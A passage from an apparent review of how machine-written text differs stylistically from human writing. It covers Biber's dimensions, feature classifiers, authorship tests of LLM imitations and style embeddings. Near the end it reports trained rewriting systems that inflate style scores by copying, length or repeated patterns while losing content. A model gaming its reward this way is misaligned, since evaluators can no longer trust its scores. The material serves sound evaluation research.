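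These differences are much clearer in a controlled comparison than in the published literature. The 24 features that Miletić and Falk retained, which include punctuation, accounted for 29 per cent of the variation between original and polished paragraphs, but only about 6 per cent of the variation between papers from before and after ChatGPT. The lower figure is understandable, because the later papers mix paragraphs that a model revised with ones that no model touched.

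Several studies of English have found that sentence length varies less in machine text than in human text. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (Park, Yu and Kim, 2026) cites two from 2024, by Opara and by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues. An average sentence length hides this difference, as it does for a single author, but readers may notice it. Miletić and Falk interviewed five researchers who had compared original and polished paragraphs. The researchers mentioned uniform sentence length as one of the signs of machine writing, though they were not very sure of their guesses.

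Park and colleagues use "burstiness" to mean variation in the length of lines of poetry. Shan and colleagues use it to mean how unevenly a text uses its words, so their burstiness results are not evidence about sentence length.

### Biber's dimensions

Counting features separately gives a long list of differences with no obvious meaning. Biber found a way to group them in 1988. He counted 67 features in a wide range of texts and used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds features which rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in stories and rare in legal contracts. Biber interpreted each group as a dimension of register:

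| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | involved, as in conversation | informational |
| 2 | narrative | non-narrative |
| 3 | reference that depends on the situation ("over there") | explicit reference |
| 4 | open persuasion | neutral exposition |
| 5 | abstract information | non-abstract information |
| 6 | elaborated on the spot | integrated |

A text's score on a dimension is the sum of its standardised rates for the features at the high end, minus the sum for those at the low end. If a text is 1.2 standard deviations above average in past-tense verbs and 0.8 above average in third-person pronouns, these two features add 2.0 to its narrative score. A dimension can combine features from the framework's three levels. For example, short words, second-person pronouns and present-tense verbs all raise the score on dimension 1.

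### The 2025 benchmark of stylistic variation

Milička and colleagues turned these dimensions into a benchmark. They gave models the first 500 words of texts from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British English that includes fiction, journalism and academic prose, and compared each model's continuation with the author's. Base models simply continued the text, but instruction-tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, so the researchers also told them to continue in the same manner and style without worrying about facts. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, many of them with more than one setting.

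This design controls for subject and genre better than a comparison of two unrelated collections. It also supplies a human baseline, because every text has two human parts. The benchmark score for a model on dimension d is

$$b_d=\frac{\text{average of }(v_{\text{human, second part}}-v_{\text{model}})}{\text{standard error of }(v_{\text{human, second part}}-v_{\text{human, first part}})}$$

where v is a text's score on the dimension. An overall score B combines the six results as the length of a vector, $B=\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_6^2}$.

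The baseline is necessary because the style of human texts changes as they go on. On dimension 1, the second parts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. A model that exactly matched the style of its 500-word prompt would have differed from the author's continuation by an average of 1.5 points.

However, a standard error describes the uncertainty of an average and shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same model would get a worse score on a larger corpus without writing any differently. With 400 texts, the standard error is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a shift of 40 standard errors equals two standard deviations. That is still large, but much less than 40 times the normal difference between two parts of a text.

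Most models wrote continuations that were more informational, more explicit in their references and less abstract than the human ones. The shift towards explicit reference was the most consistent and often very strong. The models reproduced narrative style and on-the-spot elaboration fairly well.

The base models did best. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had the best overall score, with a shift about as large as the difference between the two human parts. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the test, did very well on explicit reference, where most others failed. Two of the worst results in English came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one, it continued text without a chat format at a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word. The same set-up did very well at a temperature of 1. In the other, the chat version received the long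 instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023. With those instructions, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style under a short prompt.

Temperature had no systematic effect across models, despite that one case. Newer or larger models did not necessarily do better either. When continuing a memoir about hope, GPT-4.5 piled up adjectives ("real, deep, soul-sustaining hope"), while Llama stayed close to the writer's plain style.

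Results for single texts reveal differences between genres and a loss of variety that averages can hide. Between the plain and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fiction shifted considerably on the first two dimensions, while journalism and academic prose hardly changed. Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which had differed from one another but now had nearly the same scores, around −30 on dimension 1.

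Milička and colleagues repeated the test in Czech, using eight dimensions that linguists had worked out for that language. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score of nearly 40, almost as high as the worst models' scores in English. This comparison is rough, because the score depends on the number of texts and tends to be higher with eight dimensions than with six. But other evidence also suggests that models did worse in Czech. Some couldn't produce usable Czech, and two shifted significantly on all eight dimensions, while no model shifted significantly on all six in English.

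### Fourteen features in five kinds of text

Shan and colleagues asked whether the same features distinguish machine text from human text in every domain. They collected 4,998 human documents from Wikipedia, the how-to site wikiHow, arXiv abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories, and 39,916 documents that eight open models wrote for the same five domains. They measured fourteen features of each document: word count, sentence count, average sentence length, long words, the share of content words, punctuation, parse depth, the proportions of vowels and of consonants, two readability formulas and three measures of vocabulary use.

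Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each word's share of the text, and it is high when a text uses many words about equally often. "Tom lit the lamp" has a diversity of 1 and an entropy of 2, while "lamp, lamp, lamp, Tom" has a diversity of 0.5 and an entropy of about 0.81. Burstiness is the standard deviation of the word counts divided by their average.

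A simple classifier, logistic regression, distinguished human from generated text with 91.7 per cent accuracy over all domains together, and with at least 92 per cent in each domain separately:

| Domain | Accuracy (%) | Most useful features |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | 92.6 | lexical diversity, word count, long words |
| Reddit answers | 92.7 | share of content words, lexical diversity, burstiness |
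| Wikipedia | 93.0 | lexical diversity, entropy, burstiness |
| wikiHow | 95.7 | share of content words, entropy, lexical diversity |
| Reddit stories | 95.8 | lexical diversity, burstiness, proportion of consonants |

The researchers measured each feature's importance by scrambling its values and recording how far accuracy fell. Lexical diversity was among the five most useful features in 13 of 14 tests (one on all the texts, five by domain and eight by model), and entropy in 12. Both were higher in machine text. Entropy was more consistently useful across models than across domains. It was in the top five for all eight models, but scrambling it did not reduce accuracy for arXiv abstracts and reduced it by one percentage point for Reddit stories. The share of content words was decisive for Reddit answers and wikiHow and nearly irrelevant elsewhere.

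Average sentence length and parse depth, the features closest to the framework's syntactic and surface levels, contributed little. Scrambling either one lowered performance by at most 4 percentage points in any one domain or for any one model, and usually by 1 or 0. This probably understates their importance, because the word count, sentence count and readability formulas carry some of the same information. Even so, a profile that relied mainly on sentence length would miss most of what distinguished these machine texts.

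Differences in document length could explain the result, because a short document repeats fewer words than a long one. Shan and colleagues tested this by removing the word and sentence counts, which lowered accuracy only to 91.0 per cent. They then divided the documents into four groups by length. Accuracy stayed between 90 and 95 per cent, and lexical diversity was the most useful feature in every group.

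### Text that models only edited

The same features worked much less well on human text that a model had revised, which by these measures stays close to the original. Three of the models edited 200 human documents from each domain, following 31 instructions such as "Make the main idea clearer", producing 273,420 edited versions for analysis. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, the classifier distinguished edited from generated text 93 per cent of the time but edited from human text only 70 per cent of the time. A classifier choosing among all three kinds mistook edited text for human text in 32 per cent of cases and for generated text in 6 per cent.

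The labels don't cleanly separate the two kinds of machine text. The sample prompt for an arXiv abstract is an instruction to rephrase an existing one, which is closer to heavy editing than to writing from scratch. This may be one reason why arXiv abstracts were the hardest domain.

The effect of editing also depends on the instruction. Requests to add detail raised entropy by 0.47 standard deviations of the change, and requests for concision lowered it by 0.61. Shan and colleagues' main text reports a large overall fall in the share of content words, but their detailed tables show a rise for seven of the eight kinds of edit and almost no change for the eighth, grammar correction. These results can't both be right, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

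Editing does leave traces in particular words. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones and "consequently" 21 times, while "hence" fell to about a sixth of its human rate. None of the 14 features measures these word choices. EditLens, a neural network that takes the text itself as input, recognised edited text with 93 per cent accuracy, far better than the features did, but it was worse at distinguishing edited from fully generated text.

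### Other languages

Findings about English don't always carry over to other languages. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) compared human Hindi with text from eight models and found that sentence length varied more in the machine text, the reverse of the English result. But the human samples averaged 29 words and 1.15 sentences, against 115 to 773 words for the models, and a text with one sentence has no variation to measure. The difference in length also explains much of the human samples' greater lexical diversity, 0.84 against 0.40 to 0.60. The share of function words is a safer comparison because it is a proportion, and it was 20 per cent in the human text and between 9 and 17 per cent in the machine text. In Korean, Park and colleagues compared 189 human poems with poems by eight models, using length, spacing, the variety of line endings, the use of connecting endings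 and the variation in line length. They trained a classifier on GPT-4o's poems and tested it on the other seven models. On average, it ranked a machine poem as more machine-like than a human one about 84 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. One of the two most useful features was the variety of line endings, which is a feature of Korean grammar with no real counterpart in the English lists.

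### Which differences remain in 2026

Text from newer models is harder to recognise by simple counts, but still distinguishable. Shan and colleagues ran their classifier on 2,500 documents each from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini and reached 82 and 79 per cent, compared with 92 to 99 per cent for seven of the eight open models. For the eighth, GPT-OSS 120B, the classifier also reached 79 per cent.

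Lexical diversity still helped, ranking first for Gemini-3-Flash and fourth for GPT-5.4-mini. Neither entropy, which is half of the supposedly universal footprint, nor the share of punctuation was among the top five features for either model. The most useful features for GPT-5.4-mini were the proportions of consonants and vowels and a readability formula. Both models are small versions, so the results may differ again for their makers' strongest models.

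Dense grammar has lasted longer than any of these. Reinhart and colleagues found frequent participles and nominalisations in GPT-4o and instruction-tuned Llama models, and Colando and colleagues found them again in a group of four models, three of them from 2025. Colando and colleagues pooled the four, so their figures don't show whether the pattern is weakening in any one model. The cause is probably the training that turns a base model into an assistant, since base models came closer to human style in both Reinhart and colleagues' study and the 2025 benchmark. Nearly every model the public uses has had this training.

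The words that models favour change much faster. Mak and Walasek, whose work Colando and colleagues describe, tracked eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve" and "intricate", in 4,820 reports by British psychology students. Their use rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and fell in 2025, possibly because students were trying to hide their use of the software. A list of telltale words can therefore go out of date within a year or two.

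Uniform rhythm also persists, at least in Korean poetry. GPT-5.2 was the easiest of the seven unseen models for Park and colleagues' classifier to recognise. When they told GPT-5.2 to vary its line lengths and endings, match the length of a reference poem and use fewer connecting endings, its poems' figures moved closer to those of human poems. Five experts then ranked the poems without knowing their source. The guided poems averaged 45 points out of 80, compared with 26 for GPT-5.2's ordinary poems and 49 for the human ones. A model's default style is therefore a poor guide to what it can write when told which features to change.

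## What a close match does and does not show

An evaluator who takes a small distance as evidence of a good imitation makes three assumptions:

1. A writer's style shows in features that a program can count.
2. The fourteen or so features in a profile capture enough of it to tell one author from another.
3. If generated text comes close to an author on those features, a careful reader or an authorship test would also call it a match.

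The case for them gets weaker going down the list.

### Does style show in countable features?

Stylometry has long identified authors by counting features of their writing, from function words in the Federalist Papers to punctuation alone in thousands of books. But a count leaves out how the writer uses the feature. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a murder case that shows the difference. In 2012 Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world, then sent emails in her name to family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists could still tell their writing apart because her semicolons had a different grammatical function from his.

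A count of semicolons per sentence could have missed this. Counting each grammatical use separately would probably have caught it, so the case is a reason to improve the features rather than to stop counting.

Tone and irony seem harder to count. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* divides style into seven aspects and pushes a model's internal activations towards an author along one aspect at a time. Steering figurative language brought Reddit posts closest to their targets, as measured by a style embedding (0.46), followed by tone, perspective and structure (0.40 to 0.43). The three aspects that correspond to the framework's levels, syntax (0.33), vocabulary (0.31) and surface features (0.10), came last.

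Vocabulary, figurative language and structure are hard to separate, so the result may be less damaging than it looks. One model was told to change only one aspect of each text, and a second model judged which aspect had changed most. The second model picked the intended aspect in 99 per cent of cases for vocabulary, 51 per cent for figurative language and 26 per cent for structure. A writer who adds metaphors also changes the words and often the syntax, so counts still capture part of the effect.

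### Are fourteen features enough?

Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, trained a network on sixteen hand-chosen features to decide whether two passages had the same author. It was right 57 per cent of the time, a poor result given that guessing gives 50. A method that combined runs of three to five characters with a general text embedding reached 97.5 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair to the sixteen features because each same-author pair consisted of the first and last 500 words of a single essay. The passages therefore shared a subject, which character sequences reflect much more strongly than a short list of counts does.

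Longer lists do much better. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used two large feature sets, one of which includes psychological categories of words. A classifier given only these features identified the right author for 46 per cent of news articles by 50 journalists, 43 per cent of emails by 150 people, 36 per cent of posts by 100 Reddit users and 34 per cent of posts by 100 bloggers. Guessing would be right at most 2 per cent of the time.

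The choice of features matters as well as the number. *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch, 2022) gives examples from Reddit users, one of whom writes "CRAP DID I MISS IT" and another "oh crap". Syed and colleagues chose their features for books, and none of them measures the use of capital letters, which is the first difference a reader would notice between these two users.

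A measure that tells two authors apart may not identify either of them, just as a difference in height shows that two people are not the same person, though many people share a height. Many writers average twenty words and one comma per sentence, and the unscaled surface score could not separate Wilde from Kipling. With enough text, a large distance is therefore better evidence of a difference than a small distance is of a match.

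### Would a reader call it a match?

Suppose someone shuffles the words within every sentence of Dickens's novels. "The lamp went out because the oil had run dry" might become "Dry the because out had lamp run oil the went". Every sentence keeps its words, length and punctuation, so the lexical and surface distances from the original are both zero. Only the syntactic distance would be above zero, because a parser would build strange trees from the shuffled sentences.

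The parser also fails to detect a gentler shuffle. Swapping the singular nouns with one another throughout the novels produces sentences like "The oil went out because the lamp had run dry," which have the same structure as the originals. All three distances stay at or very near zero, although the books no longer make sense.

Real systems have produced text close to this, though evaluators can reply that they also check whether the content survives. In results published by Syed and colleagues, StyleLM had the smallest average distances of the four systems at all three levels on the Wikipedia article, yet it garbled a sentence about rewarding an AI's behaviour when it imitated Hawthorne. The result begins "If the human mind is bosoms for Heaven's sake" and goes on to say that "he" can be "induced by rewarded some types of behavior".

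The original and the rewrite each have 22 words and one comma, and both should count as complex under the rules for sentence classes. "Bosoms" and "Heaven's sake" probably make the vocabulary look more literary, which would count as moving closer to Hawthorne's style. The content check doesn't reveal the problem either, since the rewrite has a BLEU score of about 36 against the original, ignoring punctuation, which is higher than StyleLM's average of 26.7 for that article. Syed and colleagues cited their samples as evidence of "significant content preservation" and reported no ratings by outside readers.

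### How style embeddings judge a match

Researchers who work on rewriting text in an individual's style now usually evaluate the results with a style embedding. Patel and colleagues proposed this because each of their Reddit users had only 16 posts, about 500 tokens in all, too little to train a classifier. They turn the source author's posts, the target author's posts and the rewritten posts into vectors, then measure how far the rewrites have moved away from the source and towards the target.

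The three best-known embeddings differ mainly in the pairs of texts that the network learns to bring together or push apart:

| Embedding | Texts to bring together | Texts to push apart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (2021) | by the same person | by different people | subject matter counts as part of the author |
| Wegmann and colleagues (2022) | by the same person | by different people in one conversation | some subject matter remains, and it had far less training data than LUAR |
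| StyleDistance (2025) | machine-written sentences in the same style | machine-written paraphrases in another style | covers only the kinds of style that its makers thought to vary |

If someone posts mostly about college football, LUAR can use the topic to identify them, so Patel and colleagues describe it as capturing both style and content. They built one of their test sets entirely from a college football forum so that subject matter would help less in telling writers apart.

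Most 2026 papers use at least one of these embeddings. *HyperStyler* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) scores its system with LUAR, and *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* uses all three. The second paper also documents two ways to inflate the scores, copying and length. A small Llama model that was only prompted to imitate a Reddit user got the best score of any method on all three embeddings, mostly by copying the example posts. Its outputs were on average 23 times as long as the text it was supposed to rewrite. Length may be a problem even without copying, since a longer text gives the embedding more style to match.

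Different embeddings can also disagree about the same text. Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, compared systems that rewrite sentences from Project Gutenberg books, using both Wegmann and colleagues' design and a newer embedding called STAR. They also asked people to judge the output:

| System | Movement towards target, STAR | Movement towards target, Wegmann design | Readers, style (0.5 is chance) | Readers, fluency (0 to 1) |
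|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.01 | 0.21 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 with 16 examples | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| STYLL | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| TinyStyler | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ASTRAPOP | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| AuthorMix | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

STYLL, the prompting method that Patel and colleagues introduced, has the lowest STAR score of the five imitation systems but the highest score on the Wegmann embedding. The neutral paraphrase, which imitates nobody, moves 0.21 towards the target on the Wegmann embedding, almost as far as GPT-5.1 does when it tries to imitate. Thillainathan and colleagues cite the low STAR score of neutral text as a sign that STAR tracks style, and acknowledge that no such embedding is certain to be free of content. Their table suggests that some of the movement on the Wegmann embedding comes from paraphrasing alone.

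### How far human readers agree

Human judgement is hard to use as a standard for settling these disagreements because readers barely agree with one another. Thillainathan and colleagues had three people rate each of 250 rewritten sentences. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.32 for meaning, 0.19 for fluency and 0.11 for style.

The raters' style judgements had almost no correlation with the STAR score (0.10, not statistically significant). Their judgements of meaning had a correlation of 0.47 with the automatic score. The style ratings were too inconsistent for any score to track, so the low correlation doesn't show that STAR fails to measure style. The raters had no training, and a single sentence gives little evidence of anyone's style.

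Shin and colleagues gave their readers a simpler task, which was to compare a text before and after rewriting and choose the version that better matched the target author. Readers preferred HyperStyler's rewrites 61 per cent of the time. They preferred GPT-5.4's rewrites only 47 per cent of the time, so on average they found them no closer to the target than the original.

Readers and embeddings sometimes rank systems in opposite orders. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, people preferred the paper's method to TinyStyler on Reddit posts in 114 of 185 judgements, excluding ties. But TinyStyler scored higher on Wegmann and colleagues' embedding, 0.79 against 0.68. It had an advantage on that measure because it takes the same kind of embedding as input.

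### Authorship tests as judges

Researchers were testing generated text with attribution software well before chatbots. In *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution*, Manjavacas, De Gussem and colleagues (2017) trained two kinds of model on the works of 18 Latin church writers. One picked each character from the few before it, and the other, a neural network, could follow longer patterns. They wrote that the network's Latin was superficially more convincing to a human reader.

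The attribution software ranked the two the other way round. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.84 on the simpler model's garbled Latin, 0.72 on the network's and 0.81 on genuine texts. The software used runs of two to four characters, which the simpler model copied almost exactly from its training text. Judging text by fourteen counted features can lead to the same mistake, since a system can reproduce the features without making sense.

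Wang and colleagues (2025) applied such tests to present-day writers who aren't famous. They gave six models a summary of a text by one of these writers, with or without five samples of that person's writing, and asked for a new version. The table shows how often an attribution model put the imitated writer among its top five guesses when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new version.

| Kind of text | Author's own texts (%) | Summary only (%) | Summary and five samples (%) |
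|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (50 authors) | 95 | 88 | 92 |
| Emails (150) | 80 | 29 | 60 |
| Forum posts (100) | 90 | 19 | 36 |
| Blog posts (100) | 96 | 20 | 44 |

The middle column shows how much an authorship test depends on subject matter. Even without a sample of a journalist's writing, the model produced articles that the software attributed to the right journalist 88 per cent of the time, probably because each journalist covered particular topics. Writing samples helped most with emails and blogs, but the imitations were still much harder to attribute than the authors' own texts.

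Results were equally uneven for verification, which tests whether two texts have the same author. The models accepted about 96 per cent of the imitated emails but 17 to 21 per cent of the imitated blog posts.

A small distance does not always amount to a match. Wang and colleagues built a profile of counted features for each author and measured how often a text was closer to the profile of its author, or of the author it imitated, than to other authors' profiles. The figure was 82 per cent for real blog posts and 83 per cent for a sample of imitations by three models, so the imitations did as well as the real posts on this test. The verification models accepted only 19 per cent of the same imitations, and a commercial detector classified 9 per cent of them as human writing.

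Zeng and Nini tested GPT-4o on emails, text messages and tweets, using four kinds of prompt and six verification methods. The imitations failed verification. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' 96 per cent for emails, especially since both teams used emails from the energy company Enron. Subject matter probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues compared each imitation with the email it summarised, while Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite the same outsider's text for every target in a collection, so shared content could not help the imitations pass.

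Some of Zeng and Nini's methods rejected machine imitations more accurately than they rejected genuine texts by other people. They found that this was partly because the machine texts had more varied vocabulary and higher entropy than human writing. A rejection may therefore show only that a text looks machine-made, and be little evidence of how well it captures one person's style.

Jemama and Kumar reached the opposite result with academic essays. Given two paragraphs by a student, five models produced essays that the study's method attributed to that student 91 to 100 per cent of the time. The essays were still far more predictable than the students' own, with an average perplexity of about 16 against 29.5.

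*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* reports a result between these extremes. A classifier based on character sequences matched 97 per cent of unseen passages by Proust, Céline and Yourcenar to the right author, but only 66 per cent of imitations by three models from 2024 to the author imitated. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

Together, the tests suggest that imitations pass more easily in formal writing and when they share the author's subject. The results also show that the outcome of an authorship test depends on topic, genre and whether the text looks machine-made, so such a test is not a neutral way to judge the framework.

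### What counting still offers

Because the other judges disagree so much, the case for counted features is stronger than their accuracy alone would suggest. Syed and colleagues recommended their framework because people can interpret it and it needs no outside classifier. An evaluator can apply it without labelled examples or a model of the author, although the lexical level needs seed words and the syntactic level needs a parser.

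The main advantage is that an evaluator can see from a bad result what to change. If the profile shows 0.9 commas per sentence where Lincoln has 1.28, a writer can revise the text or the prompt to add commas. Park and colleagues made this kind of change when they told GPT-5.2 to vary its lines, and experts preferred the resulting poems. Anyone can also check a comma count by hand, which is not possible with a style embedding.

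Being able to see what is wrong also makes errors in the measure easier to find. Working through the rules by hand revealed the misclassified participial phrases described earlier. If an embedding treats a topic such as football as style, only a specially designed experiment will reveal it.

### When the score becomes the target

Syed and colleagues ended their paper with a plan to use these measures during generation, rewarding a system for coming closer to the author at each level and penalising it for moving away. This would undermine the measures as a test. A score is informative when a system that matches an author's semicolons has usually learned something about how the author writes. A system rewarded for improving the score can match the semicolons without learning this.

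Wilde's sentences are about as long as Kipling's but contain fewer semicolons, 0.05 per sentence against 0.57. A program asked to rewrite Wilde in Kipling's style could put a semicolon after a random word in every second sentence. This would raise the average to 0.55 and almost remove the difference on the one surface measure that clearly separates the two writers.

Singh and colleagues ran into this problem when their reinforcement learning system learned to repeat patterns and lost the content. Newer systems trained on embedding scores show it too. In Shin and colleagues' tests on blog posts, a version of ASTRAPOP, which uses reinforcement-style training, moved the text furthest towards the target style of any system, with a score of 0.255. Its meaning score was 0.014 out of 1, so almost nothing of the original text survived. That version was rewarded for length rather than style, but the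 result still shows that a high style score does not guarantee that the content is preserved.

In a more direct test, Thillainathan and colleagues retrained ASTRAPOP on a reward that combined the STAR score with a meaning score. Compared with the version without reward training, the STAR score rose from 0.16 to 0.18, while the score on the Wegmann design, which was not in the reward, stayed at 0.26. The meaning score fell from 0.63 to 0.55 even though it was in the reward. The small gain in style appeared only on the embedding used in training.

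The researchers' own system did better under the same reward, scoring well on both embeddings. It adjusts only about 128 numbers that control how to mix existing author-specific models, which may leave it less room to exploit the score. The comparison was possible only because the researchers kept one measure out of training. A developer who trains on the three distances would also need to hold out a measure, and function-word frequencies would be a natural choice because the framework leaves them out.

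### Likeness and quality

A close match does not show that the writing is good. In Thillainathan and colleagues' study, readers judged TinyStyler's sentences nearly as close to the target author as AuthorMix's (0.61 against 0.63) but rated their fluency much lower (0.49 against 0.89). One TinyStyler output consists of a short clause followed by "and tell you all" four times, yet it scored 0.80 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how well it preserved the meaning.

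GPT-5.1 had the opposite profile. Readers gave it 1.51 out of 2 for preserving meaning, close to AuthorMix's 1.61, and 0.77 for fluency, but only 0.40 for style. Its prose was competent but didn't sound like the author it was imitating. An evaluator might prefer it for ordinary correspondence, but not for imitating Hawthorne.

Improving a text can make it a worse imitation. Patel and colleagues left fluency out of their evaluation because real Reddit posts are full of slang and loose grammar. In their college football set, the target authors' posts scored from 0.57 to 0.92 for fluency. A polished rewrite that scored 0.92 would be a poor imitation of the author whose posts scored 0.57.
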